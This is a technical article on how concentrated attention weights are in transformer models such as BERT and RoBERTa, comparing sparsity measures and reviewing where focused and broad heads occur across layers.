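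In physics, the random energy model is a simplified model of a material whose possible states have random energies. At high temperature the material moves among many states, and at low temperature a few states dominate. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses the mathematics of this model to study attention in transformers before training, including how highly concentrated attention can make training unstable.

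For normal scores, attention changes from spread out to concentrated around $\sigma = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is 3.1 for 128 tokens and 3.5 for 512. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) derives this threshold for very long rows. Below it, the sum of the squared weights shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer, because more tokens share the attention, while above it a few tokens keep a substantial share however long the row is. The approximate entropy formula, $\ln n - \sigma^2/2$, reaches zero at the same threshold.

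The change is gradual in rows of realistic length. *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) looked at 16, 64 and 256 keys with random scores. The effective number of keys sharing the attention began to fall at σ of about 1, was still between 3 and 6 at the threshold, and reached about 2 at twice the threshold. The actual entropy is therefore above zero where the formula gives zero.

Trained heads can also depart from the model because a few tokens have scores that don't belong to the bell curve. Suppose a row of 128 tokens has 127 normal scores with σ = 1 and a single score of 12, perhaps for a special token. That token gets 99.9% of the attention. The other weights still form a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, but its middle is at about 0.000006, nearly 800 times lower than the formula predicts for σ = 1. A histogram can therefore look lognormal even when the attention isn't shared as the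 formula implies, so comparing the middle of the curve with its predicted position is a better check than looking at its shape.

*Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) checks whether attention scores are normally distributed in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It compares the scores in each layer with a normal distribution, using one 454-token passage from Wikipedia. The comparison leaves out the first token as an outlier. That token was an attention sink, meaning that it drew a large share of the attention whatever its relevance. The plots also combine all the heads in a layer, so they cannot show whether the scores in a single head are normal.

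Tzachristas and colleagues tested BERT-base. In inputs of 512 tokens, it took 300 tokens on average to hold 99.9% of a row's attention, 206 to hold 99% and 124 to hold 95%. No single σ fits all three results, since normal scores would need a σ of about 2.9 to match the first, 2.6 the second and 2.3 the third. This is partly because the averages mix very different heads. In 128-token inputs, it took 123 tokens to hold 99% of the attention in one first-layer head, but 1.1 in a third-layer head. The first figure corresponds to σ = 0.6, and the second is too extreme for the formula to apply. Tzachristas and colleagues also report that real attention has heavier tails than the normal model, meaning more extreme scores, and that its distribution depends on the context.

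The model also doesn't explain why the rows in RoBERTa's third example head differ so much. For a given query, the standard deviation of the scores is proportional to the length of the query vector. If the vector's 64 entries were independent normal numbers, most queries would have lengths within about 9% of the average, and the histograms of different rows would have nearly the same width. In a head whose rows range from slightly to very sparse, the queries or the keys must have more structure than independent normal entries would.

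### Token identities and the lowest bin

A histogram does not show which token received each weight, so shuffling the weights within each row would not change it. A head that always puts 97% of each row's weight on the previous token can have the same histogram as a head that always puts 97% on [SEP]. Telling the two heads apart requires a heat map of the attention or the average weight that each kind of token receives.

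Ji and colleagues start their histograms at $10^{-8}$, but their code used $10^{-10}$ as the smallest value when rounding weights on a logarithmic scale. If 90% of a row's weights are $10^{-9}$, the share below the floor is 90% with a floor of $10^{-8}$ and 0% with a floor of $10^{-10}$, although the output would be practically the same either way. The figure of 96% for RoBERTa's very sparse head is therefore meaningful only together with its floor of $10^{-8}$.

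Precision can also change this part of the plot. In fp16, all numbers below about 0.00006 are multiples of the smallest positive one, so small weights round to a few values that look like separate spikes near the left edge of a logarithmic plot. The smallest weights become exactly zero.

Zeros have no logarithm. The program can count them in the lowest bin or raise them to the floor before taking logarithms, but it should not drop them. NumPy's histogram function, for example, ignores values outside the chosen range, and its density option then normalizes over only the values that remain. If 95% of a row's weights were below the floor, the histogram would describe only the other 5%, and the row would look much less sparse than it is.

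## Measuring how concentrated one token's attention is

A histogram describes each attention row with a whole curve, so researchers usually reduce the row to a single number before comparing heads. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of rows in opposite order.

Row A and Row B are made-up rows of attention weights over 100 tokens. Row A gives a weight of 0.505 to one token and 0.005 to each of the other 99, so one token gets about half of the attention and the rest is spread evenly. Row B gives 0.0991 to each of ten tokens and 0.0001 to each of the other 90, so ten tokens share 99% of the attention.

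| Measure | Possible range for 100 tokens | Row A | Row B | More focused row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold share (weights below 0.001) | 0% to 99% | 0% | 90% | B |
| 50% count | 1 to 50 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 90% count | 1 to 90 | 80 | 10 | B |
| Entropy, in nats | 0 to 4.61 | 2.97 | 2.37 | B |
| Effective number of tokens | 1 to 100 | 19 | 11 | B |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | B |
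| Largest weight | 0.01 to 1 | 0.505 | 0.099 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0 to 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 | B |

Row A is more focused by the 50% count, but Row B is more focused by the threshold share, the 90% count and the entropy.

### Threshold share

For a threshold t, the threshold share of row i is

$$T_i(t) = \frac{\text{number of tokens } j \text{ with } \alpha_{ij} < t}{n}$$

The share of weights below a threshold t is easy to compute and shows directly how many weights a program could skip. However, it depends on the input length and can change abruptly with the threshold. At t = 0.001, the share is 0% for Row A and 90% for Row B. At t = 0.01, it is 99% for Row A and still 90% for Row B, so the order is reversed.

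The threshold share also doesn't show how much attention the small weights add up to. It only gives an upper limit, because weights below t sum to less than t times their number. If 80% of the weights in a 320-token row are below 0.001, those 256 weights sum to less than 0.256. The actual total could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter, so it is worth reporting as well.

### The 50% count and the 90% count

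These measures count how many tokens it takes to reach a given share of the attention, starting with the largest weight. If $\alpha_{(1)}$ is the largest weight in the row, $\alpha_{(2)}$ the second largest and so on, the count for a target share p is

$$K_p = \min\{k : \alpha_{(1)} + \alpha_{(2)} + \dots + \alpha_{(k)} \geq p\}$$

The smallest possible value is 1. The largest is pn, rounded up, which an even row reaches.

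Ji and colleagues used p = 0.5. They reasoned that because a row's weights sum to 1, a few very large weights must leave many others near zero, so they took a low 50% count as a sign of many tiny weights.

A low 50% count shows that some tokens stand out, but not that the other weights are negligible. Row A's 50% count is 1, the lowest possible, yet none of its weights is below 0.001. In a 320-token row with a 50% count of 10, the other 310 tokens can still share half of the attention, with an average weight of 0.0016, about half of the uniform weight.

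The 50% count can also jump when one weight changes. If the largest weight in Row A fell from 0.505 to 0.4 and the other tokens shared the difference equally, the count would rise from 1 to 18.

Ramsauer and colleagues used p = 0.9 to estimate how many stored patterns a row averages over. Their class limits of N/2, N/8 and N/32 are 50, 12.5 and about 3 tokens in a row of 100. A head with a median count of 80, like Row A's, would be in the broadest class, which they describe as averaging over a very large number of patterns. That description would fit only half of Row A's attention, because the other half goes to a single token. A head with a median count of 10, like Row B's, would be in the second most concentrated class.

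The 90% count includes more of the row than the 50% count, but it still ignores how the attention is divided among the tokens it counts. For example, a row with ten weights of 0.1 and a row with one weight of 0.82 and eighteen of 0.01 both need 9 tokens to reach 90%.

### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

Entropy uses every weight in the row and needs neither a threshold nor a target share:

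$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and ln n when every token gets the same amount. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Some programs use base-2 logarithms and report bits, which gives numbers 1.44 times as large. Row A, for example, has an entropy of 2.97 nats, or 4.28 bits. A weight of exactly zero should contribute zero, but a program that multiplies 0 by ln 0 without handling this case will return an error value for the whole row.

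Nats are hard to picture. Raising e to the power of the entropy turns them into an effective number of tokens:

$$N_i = \exp(H_i)$$

If m tokens share the attention equally and the others get none, the entropy is ln m and the effective number is m. Row B is close to this case, with ten large, nearly equal weights and an effective number of 11.

Row A has an effective number of 19, although no group of 19 tokens stands out in it. Its 99 small weights hold half of the attention but contribute 2.62 of its 2.97 nats of entropy. The entropy of such a row depends strongly on its length. If one token gets exactly half of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is $2\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 23 for 128 tokens and 45 for 512, while the 50% count is 1 at both lengths.

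The average over rows also depends on whether one takes the exponential of the entropy before or after averaging. Suppose one row puts all its attention on a single token and another spreads it evenly over 100 tokens. Their effective numbers are 1 and 100, which average to 50.5. Averaging the entropies first and then taking the exponential gives 10. Both calculations are legitimate, but results from different studies are comparable only if they use the same one.

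Dividing the entropy by ln n gives a number between 0 and 1 for any input longer than one token. The highest possible value is then the same at every length, but the score can still change with length. A head that attends equally to ten tokens scores 0.50 for 100 tokens and 0.37 for 512. A head that attends equally to a tenth of the text scores 0.50 and 0.63 at those lengths. The score stays constant only if the effective number of tokens grows as a fixed power of n; a score of 0.5, for example, always means $\sqrt{n}$ effective tokens.

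### Largest weight and Gini coefficient

The largest weight, $\alpha_{(1)}$, lies between 1/n and 1. It is the simplest way to find rows that depend on a single token, and its meaning doesn't change with the length of the text. But it contains almost no information about the other tokens. For example, a row that splits its attention 0.505 to 0.495 between two tokens has the same largest weight as Row A.

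Another measure, common in physics, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Like the exponential of the entropy, it is called an effective number and equals m when m tokens share the attention equally. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so it is 3.9 for Row A and 10.2 for Row B, the opposite order to the entropy version. A study that reports an effective number of tokens therefore needs to give its formula.

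The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares the sorted weights with an even distribution:

$$G_i = \frac{n+1}{n} - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,\alpha_{(k)}$$

For a row of n attention weights, the Gini coefficient is 0 if the weights are equal and 1 − 1/n if all the attention is on one token. If m tokens share the attention equally, it is 1 − m/n, so the values for focused rows are very close together in long inputs. At 512 tokens, the coefficient is 0.998 for a row that attends to one token and 0.980 for a row that attends equally to ten, even though the two rows might serve quite different functions. The coefficient is better at separating moderately uneven rows from even ones.

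### When the measures agree

The disagreement over Rows A and B comes from the way their attention accumulates. Adding up the weights from the largest down gives these running totals:

| Tokens included | Row A | Row B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.496 |
| 6 | 0.530 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.991 |
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Row A has the higher cumulative weight for the first five tokens, and Row B has the higher cumulative weight from the sixth until both reach 1. The largest weight and the 50% count depend on the start of the list, where Row A is higher, while the 90% count depends on a point much further down. Raising the target from 50% to 60% reverses the order, because reaching 60% takes 20 tokens in Row A and 7 in Row B.

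One row majorizes another if its running total is at least as high at every rank. It is then at least as concentrated as the other row by the largest weight, both counts, the entropy and the Gini coefficient. The threshold share is an exception, because it can be higher for an even row than for a row with all its weight on one token.

### Dispersion

The measures so far describe one row. Ji and colleagues defined dispersion to measure how much the rows in a head differ. For each row, they found the bin in which the cumulative histogram reaches 0.5. Dispersion is the standard deviation of these bin numbers across the head's rows.

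The cumulative histogram reaches 0.5 at the row's median weight, so this 0.5 differs from the one in the 50% count. The median is 0.005 for Row A and 0.0001 for Row B. If half of a head's rows looked like Row A and half like Row B, the standard deviation of the medians would be 0.85 orders of magnitude on the logarithmic axis. Converting this into dispersion requires the bin width.

Dispersion can be low in either a broad or a focused head, as long as the rows resemble each other. It also doesn't capture differences below the left edge of the histogram. If more than half of every row's weights are under $10^{-8}$, all the curves reach 0.5 in the first bin and the dispersion is zero, even if the rows differ in their larger weights.

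### Large weights and the share they hold

Row A is an artificial example, but a similar problem arises whenever someone infers from a few large weights that most tokens don't matter. This inference is common in work on text-generating models, which keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. Discarding some of them saves space, and attention maps with a few bright spots seem to justify it. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, distinguish the number of weights above a threshold from the number of tokens needed to hold a target share of the attention. They show that the first can be small while the second is a large part of the text. (They treat the effect on the head's output as a separate question.)

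Their clearest example uses independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ. Let η be the share of attention one is willing to leave out, so that η = 0.1 corresponds to the 90% count. In a long row, the fraction of tokens one has to keep approaches

$$\frac{K_{1-\eta}}{n} \to \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta) - \sigma\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

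The formula comes from comparing two bell curves. The first is the distribution of the scores, centred on 0. The softmax weights each token in proportion to exp(s), where s is its score, and multiplying the first curve by exp(s) gives a second bell curve of the same width, centred on σ². The second curve shows how attention is distributed across the scores. The tokens that receive 90% of the attention are those above the score that has 90% of the second curve's area above it. The share of the first curve's area above that same score is the fraction of tokens needed.

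At σ = 1 this cutoff is −0.28, so one has to keep every token with an above-average score and some with below-average scores, or 61% of the row. Keeping half of the attention requires only 16% of the row.

| Standard deviation of the scores, σ | Tokens needed for 50% of the attention | Tokens needed for 90% | Effective number from entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | 78% | 88% |
| 1 | 16% | 61% | 61% |
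| 2 | 2% | 24% | 14% |

All the figures are percentages of the row's length. No fixed rule converts one measure into another, even when the scores always follow a normal distribution. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 reduces the 50% count to about a seventh of its value, but the 90% count only to about two fifths.

Yang and Li prove that the same kind of row has very few large weights, using a threshold that about ln n weights exceed. For 512 tokens and σ = 1, about six weights exceed 0.011, which is nearly six times the uniform weight. Under the normal model, these six together receive only about 11% of the attention, although they would look like bright spots on a heat map. It takes about 313 tokens to reach 90%.

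The contrast grows with the length of the row. In a row of 131,072 tokens, about twelve weights exceed the corresponding threshold, and together they hold about 0.3% of the attention. Reaching 90% of the attention still takes 61% of the tokens, or about 80,000.

Tzachristas and colleagues had published an equivalent formula eight months earlier. The version in their abstract is correct, but a later section has 1 − ε where it should have ε, the share left out. For 10,000 tokens, σ = 1 and a target of 99%, the correct formula gives 9,077 tokens, which matches their simulation, while the misprinted one gives about 4.

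How well the example applies to a real head depends on how close that head's scores are to a normal distribution. *Spark Transformer* (2025) offers some support for the normal assumption. It reports near-normal scores in a model that limits each token's attention to about 256 others by treating the scores as a normal sample. However, that model was trained with the limit in place, so its scores may not resemble BERT's. Yang and Li examined the vectors inside three trained models and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The formula is best taken as a counterexample, which proves that a small number of large weights is not enough to show that few tokens hold most of the attention.

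### A theory based on counting weights

In *Attention is Naturally Sparse with Gaussian Distributed Input*, Deng, Song and Yang (2024) call a row (ε, k)-sparse if at least n − k of its weights are no larger than ε. This definition is closely related to the threshold share. Row B is (0.001, 10)-sparse because 90 of its 100 weights are below 0.001. Row A needs 80 tokens to hold 90% of its attention, yet it is (0.005, 1)-sparse, which sounds even more concentrated than row B.

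The theory assumes that the numbers entering the attention layer follow a normal distribution after layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's vector. Deng and colleagues conclude from this that the scores in a row are also normally distributed, with a variance R that depends on the layer's learned parameters. They then derive a value of ε for which a row is (ε, k)-sparse with probability at least 0.9999. A larger R gives a smaller ε, so they recommend using fast approximations of attention first in layers with large parameters. They acknowledge that the normal assumption "does not hold strongly" for long texts and for large models trained on extensive data.

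They also describe their bound as loose. For 512 tokens, k = 256 and R = 1, the formula gives ε = 0.036, so the theorem guarantees that at least 256 weights in a row are below 0.036. At least 485 must be below it in any case, because the weights in a row sum to 1 and no more than 27 of them can exceed 0.036.

With R = 4, the formula gives ε = 0.0013, which does rule out some rows. Even so, 256 weights of that size could add up to a third of the attention. Deng and colleagues' error bound for their fast algorithm contains the number of omitted weights times ε. This product can be large even when every omitted weight is small.

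They revised the paper in February 2025 and retitled it *How Sparse Attention Approximates Exact Attention?* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2024). They conclude that the largest $n^C$ weights, where C is a constant between 0 and 1, are enough to approximate the attention matrix with an error that shrinks as the text gets longer. They also warn that keeping only about ln n weights may leave an error that doesn't shrink, and recommend letting the number grow with the text.

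This result and the 61% result concern different quantities, though they seem to conflict because $n^C$ becomes a vanishing fraction of $n$ in a long text. According to Yang and Li, the earlier analysis shows how well the selected weights approximate the matrix, but does not determine how much of the attention they hold. Thousands of omitted weights can each be close to zero and still add up to most of the row.

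### Score gaps and longer inputs

Yang and Li also give a condition under which a limited number of tokens holds most of the attention, however long the text. When the scores in a row are sorted from highest to lowest, the gap between the top score and each later score must grow faster than the logarithm of the rank, by a fixed factor and all the way down the list. Apart from a constant offset, each doubling of the rank must lower the score by more than 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

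Softmax turns a difference between scores into a ratio between weights. If each score falls below the top score by twice the natural logarithm of its rank, the second weight is a quarter of the first and the third is a ninth. The sum of the weights, relative to the largest, then stays bounded however long the row is, and six tokens are enough for 90% of the attention. If the difference is only half the logarithm of the rank, the weights fall so slowly that this sum keeps growing with the length of the row, and in a long row about 81% of the tokens are needed to reach 90%.

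A single gap can also guarantee that a group of tokens holds most of the attention, but only if it is very large. Tzachristas and colleagues proved a bound that uses only the gap between the scores of the last token kept and the first one left out. Under this bound, the gap must be at least 6.5 to guarantee that the top 16 of 128 tokens hold 99% of the attention. The average gap at that point in BERT-base was 0.09. Many rows may still reach 99% with few tokens, but checking this requires more than a single gap.

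Row A shows why the condition has to hold for the whole list. Its top score is 4.6 above the other 99, but those 99 are equal. If the text grew to 1,000 tokens and the new tokens had that same lower score, the largest weight would fall from 0.505 to 0.092, and the 50% count would rise from 1 to 450. Under the same change, Row B's ten large weights would still hold 91% of the attention, and its 90% count would stay at 10.

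Measurements on short texts can fail to predict how many tokens are needed to cover the attention in long ones. Yang and Li fitted a curve to the score gaps of several text-generating models at about 4,000 tokens (4K) and used it to predict how many tokens they would need to keep at 128K. The predictions differed from the measured numbers by a factor of more than 1.5. The count of large weights, however, behaved predictably. In each model, the number of weights larger than a tenth of the row's largest weight grew more slowly than the text in at least 96% of the heads they could assess.

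BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can't run into this problem on the same scale, but its counts still change with length. Tzachristas and colleagues found that it took an average of 35 tokens to cover 95% of the attention in 128-token inputs, and 124 tokens in 512-token inputs. As a fraction of the row, the count fell slightly, from 28% to 24%.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

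| Question | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| How many weights could a program skip at a given cutoff? | Threshold share, together with the total of the skipped weights |
| Does one token dominate the row? | Largest weight |
| How many tokens receive the main part of the attention? | 50% count |
| How many tokens must a program keep to preserve most of the attention? | 90% count, or a higher target such as 99% |
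| How broad is the attention when every weight counts? | Entropy or its exponential |
| How close is the row to its maximum entropy, whatever its length? | Entropy divided by ln n |
| How unequal are the weights overall? | Gini coefficient |
| Do the rows in a head have similar histograms? | Dispersion |

The 50% and 90% counts are most useful together when profiling a whole model, because either one alone would hide differences in how the weight is spread. A row with counts of 1 and 80 has one dominant token and the remaining weight spread over many others, while a row with counts of 6 and 10 has most of its weight on a small group. Both counts come from the same sorted list, so reporting the second adds almost no computation.

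## Which layers and heads are focused and which are broad

In BERT and RoBERTa, attention is usually broadest in the first layer, most focused around the middle of the network, and somewhat broader again in the last layers. Ji and colleagues found this pattern with the 50% count, and Ramsauer and colleagues found it with the 90% count. Clark and colleagues measured entropy and also found the broadest heads near the bottom of the network. A head's layer is only a rough guide to how focused it is, because even the first layer contains some focused heads.

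### Three profiles by layer

Ji and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to reach half of the attention in each row, then averaged the counts for each head. Most heads in RoBERTa averaged fewer than ten tokens, while a perfectly even row of 320 tokens would need 160. The first layer was the main exception, with seven of its twelve heads averaging more than ten. The counts fell in deeper layers and rose again in the last two. The pattern was the same in the pretrained RoBERTa and the one fine-tuned on SQuAD, and similar in both versions of BERT.

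Ramsauer and colleagues' four classes, based on each head's median 90% count, are common in different layers of a pretrained BERT-base:

| Class | Median 90% count | Tokens at N = 512 | Where the class is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | above N/2 | more than 256 | layer 1 |
| Large | above N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| Medium | above N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | higher layers |
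| Small | up to N/32 | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

The typical head spreads its attention over more than 256 tokens in the first layer, 16 or fewer in the middle layers, and 17 to 64 in the later layers.

Clark and colleagues published their entropies by layer as a plot, but they also reported which heads put most of their attention on a neighbouring token. Side by side, the three profiles look like this:

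| Layers | Ji and colleagues: mean 50% count | Ramsauer and colleagues: median 90% count | Clark and colleagues: entropy and attention to neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | more than 10 tokens in seven of twelve RoBERTa heads | often more than half of the tokens | some heads with particularly high entropy; one focused on the next token |
| 2 to 5 | falling | in layers 3 to 5, often between an eighth and a half of the tokens | some broad heads; five focused on the previous or next token |
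| 6 to 8 | low | often at most 1/32 of the tokens | three heads focused on the previous or next token |
| 9 to 12 | rising in layers 11 and 12 | often between 1/32 and an eighth of the tokens | very broad attention from [CLS] in layer 12 |

The profiles agree about the first layer, and the two counts also agree about the middle and final layers. The counts seem to disagree about layers 3 to 5, where Ji and colleagues' counts were already falling but many of the heads Ramsauer and colleagues measured still needed 65 tokens or more. None of the three groups applied all the measures to the same rows, so any explanation of this difference is partly a guess.

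### Broad heads in the first layers

Clark and colleagues report that the broadest heads typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word. They describe such a head's output as roughly a "bag of vectors", an average over the sentence in which no word stands out.

The 10% limit alone is weak evidence of breadth, because ten tokens could share all of a row's attention without exceeding it. In a 128-token input, the uniform weight is 0.8%, so 10% is almost 13 times as large. The entropies are better evidence, and they were particularly high for some heads in the first layer. The first-layer BERT head mentioned earlier does attend to almost every token, since it needed 123 of 128 tokens to hold 99% of its attention.

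Ramsauer and colleagues suggested that such heads could do without queries and keys, because a head that averages over most of the text may not need weights that depend on the words. In their proposed replacement, each position has a learned centre and width, and the attention weights follow a bell curve around that centre whatever the text contains. For 512 positions, this takes 1,024 parameters per head. The query and key matrices of a BERT-base head have 98,304, which is 96 times as many.

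Some heads in the lower layers are focused. Clark and colleagues found four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, that on average put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others, one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2, put more than half on the next token. Six of these nine heads are in the first four layers, where averaging over a whole layer would hide them among the broad ones.

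### Why layers 3 to 5 look different

The two counts most likely disagree because they stop at different points in the row. A head can reach half of its attention in a few tokens and still need many more to reach 90%.

If a head's scores are normally distributed, we can estimate how far apart its 50% and 90% counts can be. Suppose the top 10 of 320 tokens hold half of the head's attention. Under the formula from the previous section, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and it takes about 89 tokens to hold 90%. That is 28% of the row, well inside the large class. Across the whole large class, heads with normal scores have 50% counts from about 3 to 32. So "fewer than ten tokens" and "a large number of tokens" can both describe the same head.

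Real heads may instead reach the same result by giving about half of their attention to one token and spreading the rest evenly, like Row A in the previous section. The clusters described below suggest that many heads in BERT-large attend strongly to a few tokens and broadly to the rest.

BERT-base's counts rise with input length, so Ramsauer and colleagues' long inputs probably add to the difference in raw numbers. Their class limits also grow with input length, which removes most of this effect from the classes. The choice of model is a less convincing explanation, since Ji and colleagues saw similar behaviour in BERT and RoBERTa.

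### Focused heads in the middle layers

In layers 6 to 8 of BERT-base, many heads give 90% of their attention to 16 or fewer of 512 tokens. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP] (discussed in the next section), so these heads often aren't focused on the most relevant words.

In an experiment with arithmetic, attention was focused in the middle layers and seems to have followed the structure of the input. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, fine-tuned BERT-base on ListOps, a set of nested problems such as finding the maximum of a list in which one entry is the minimum of another list. They plotted the entropy of every head for three sequences. The lowest values were mostly in layers 6 to 11, and attention became broad again in layer 12.

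Layers 6 and 10 had some of the lowest entropies. In layer 6, the numbers tended to attend to the operator of their own list, such as MAX or MIN. In layer 10, most of the attention went to the correct answers of the inner lists, which a person would write down as intermediate steps.

This led Ballout and colleagues to fine-tune a single layer, together with the normalization parameters throughout the network. On a simplified version of ListOps, accuracy was 86.1% when they trained layer 10 and 80.8% when they trained layer 12, compared with 95.1% when they trained the whole model. On the original version, the accuracies were 54.5%, 52.8% and 61.6%, respectively.

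The entropy profile matches the one for ordinary text, but it comes from only three sequences. The fine-tuning test compares only two layers, so it can't show that layer 10 did better because its attention was more focused. Layer 10 also has two more layers above it that can use what it learns, which alone might explain the result.

### The last layers

In Ji and colleagues' profile, both the mean and the standard deviation of the 50% count rise in the last two layers. The rows within a head therefore differ more there, and a minority of very broad rows could explain part of the increase in the mean. Ramsauer and colleagues' results suggest that such rows don't explain all of it, because they found wider attention in the higher layers than in layers 6 to 8 even when using medians, which a few broad rows can't move much.

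Attention from [CLS] is especially broad in layer 12, BERT's last layer. Clark and colleagues measured it separately and found an average entropy of 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective tokens in segments of up to 128. This is 80% of the highest possible entropy. In most other layers, [CLS] had about the same entropy as the average token.

They attribute this to next-sentence prediction, which uses the final vector of [CLS] and so favors gathering information from the whole input into that token just before the end of the network. This is plausible for [CLS], but it can't explain why attention in the last layers is broader in general. [CLS] accounts for only one row of each attention matrix, and RoBERTa shows the same rise in the 50% count although it was trained without next-sentence prediction.

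Ramsauer and colleagues hypothesize more generally that the medium-sized heads in the higher layers collect the information needed for the model's task. They recommend these heads as the main target for improving BERT. The counts are compatible with this hypothesis but do not test it, since they measure only how many tokens a head uses and not what it does with them.

### When heads become focused

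Ramsauer and colleagues tracked each head's distribution of 90% counts while they trained their small BERT, to see how the classes develop. Training took 1.45 million steps, or about four days on one graphics card.

Many heads in the middle layers switched to the small class around 9,000 to 10,000 steps into training, less than 1% of the way through. In this model, a head is in the small class if at most 4 of 128 tokens hold 90% of its attention. The switch happened at the same time as the second big drop in the model's prediction error.

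The timing in one small model isn't enough to tell whether the heads' switch to focused attention caused the error to drop, the drop caused the switch, or something else caused both. Ramsauer and colleagues asked whether the switch was useful or a side effect that might even do harm.

Harm is possible because a very focused head can be hard to retrain. Training changes the attention scores by measuring how the weights respond to them, and for a token's own score this response is

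$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, but only 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. Once a token has nearly all of the attention, a small change in its score barely changes its weight, so the head receives little training signal.

To check this, Ramsauer and colleagues measured how strongly the attention weights in a row respond to changes in the row's scores. They squared the response of each weight to each score, added the squares, and took the square root. In a row of 128 tokens, the result is 0.5 if two tokens share the attention equally, 0.09 if all the tokens share it equally, and about 0.01 if one token has 99% of it. They found that the heads in the small class stayed almost unchanged for the rest of training.

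However, by this calculation, only the heads in this class that focus on a single token should be stuck, and those that split their attention among two to four tokens should be easy to change. The number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the attention does not separate the two kinds well, because it is low for both.

### Translation models with learned sparsity

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* studied translation models with six encoder layers of eight heads, in which training determined how sparse each head should be. Each head used α-entmax instead of softmax, with its own learned α between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax, the sparsest setting).

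The heads' settings started at random values. Most heads first moved towards softmax, but after about 1,000 steps some turned back and became sparser. One head in the second encoder layer fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2, among the sparsest. By the end of training on English-German translation, the encoder heads had formed two groups, one with settings near 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5.

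This mixture did not reduce translation quality. The English-German model scored 26.93 on the standard BLEU scale, which compares a machine translation with a human one, while the softmax model scored 26.02. The gains on three other language pairs were between 0.1 and 0.2 points, too small to mean much.

Heads in the last layers were denser on average than heads in the first layers, meaning they gave non-zero weight to more tokens. Ji and colleagues cite this work in support of "sparse deeper layers", but it found the opposite.

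The conflict with BERT may be smaller than it looks, because a dense head can still concentrate most of its attention on one token. One head in the first encoder layer had a setting of 1.05, almost a softmax, and so gave some weight to nearly every token. But when the current token was a question word, the head put 99.5% of its attention on the question mark at the end of the sentence. By density, this head would be one of the broadest in the model, although its rows for question words would be among the most focused by entropy or the 50% count.

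A head with only a few non-zero weights can't be broad, so the heads in the sparse group are focused. The dense group could contain both focused and broad heads. The model's purpose and its smaller number of layers might also affect the profile. Testing this would require computing the same count or the entropy for both models.

Heads in these translation models can also be focused without any attention weight being exactly zero. The ordinary softmax version had three heads that attended to the previous token, with a median average weight of 93.5%. The version with learned settings showed this behaviour only slightly more strongly, with four such heads and a median of 95.9%.

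### Four kinds of heads in BERT-large

BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, so its pattern of focused and broad heads may differ. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) grouped all 384 heads of a BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD by where their attention goes, but did not directly measure how concentrated it was.

For each head, they averaged over 1,000 SQuAD items how much attention a token gives to itself, to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, and to tokens in 16 bands of distance. This produced 21 numbers per head. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divided the heads into four groups, which they named after the patterns in the heat maps:

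- Dense heads spread their attention over distant tokens and give little to the special tokens and punctuation.
- Diagonal heads attend mostly to nearby tokens.
- Vertical heads attend mostly to the special tokens and punctuation, which show up as vertical stripes because many tokens attend to the same column.
- Dense-and-vertical heads combine these stripes with broad attention to distant tokens.

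The dense heads are mainly in the early layers, which agrees with the other profiles. The dense-and-vertical heads are mainly in the middle layers, and the vertical heads in the higher ones. If the vertical heads are the most focused, BERT-large becomes most focused later than BERT-base, even relative to its depth. But the clusters can't confirm this, because they describe distance and type of token. A diagonal head, for instance, might attend to one neighbour or to many, because each distance band is 20 tokens wide in a 320-token input.

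Guan and colleagues then tested how much each group of heads matters by either setting all of its attention weights to zero, which removes the heads' output, or replacing them with uniform weights. They did not retrain the model, which had an accuracy of 82.9% on SQuAD before any change.

| Group | Heads | Mainly in | Accuracy with weights set to zero | Accuracy with uniform weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
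| Dense | 100 (26.0%) | early layers | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | 102 (26.6%) | almost all layers | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense-and-vertical | 131 (34.1%) | middle layers | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical | 51 (13.3%) | higher layers | 81.4% | 53.2% |

(The numbers of heads follow from the published percentages. For the diagonal group the paper gives 25.56%, which is not a whole number of heads and is probably a misprint for 26.56%.)

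How broadly a head attends is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the 100 dense heads lowered performance by 2.9 percentage points, and removing the 51 vertical heads lowered it by 1.4, or about 0.03 points per head for each group. Removing both groups together lowered it by 7.5 points, more than the two separate losses combined, so each group seems to partly compensate when the other is removed.

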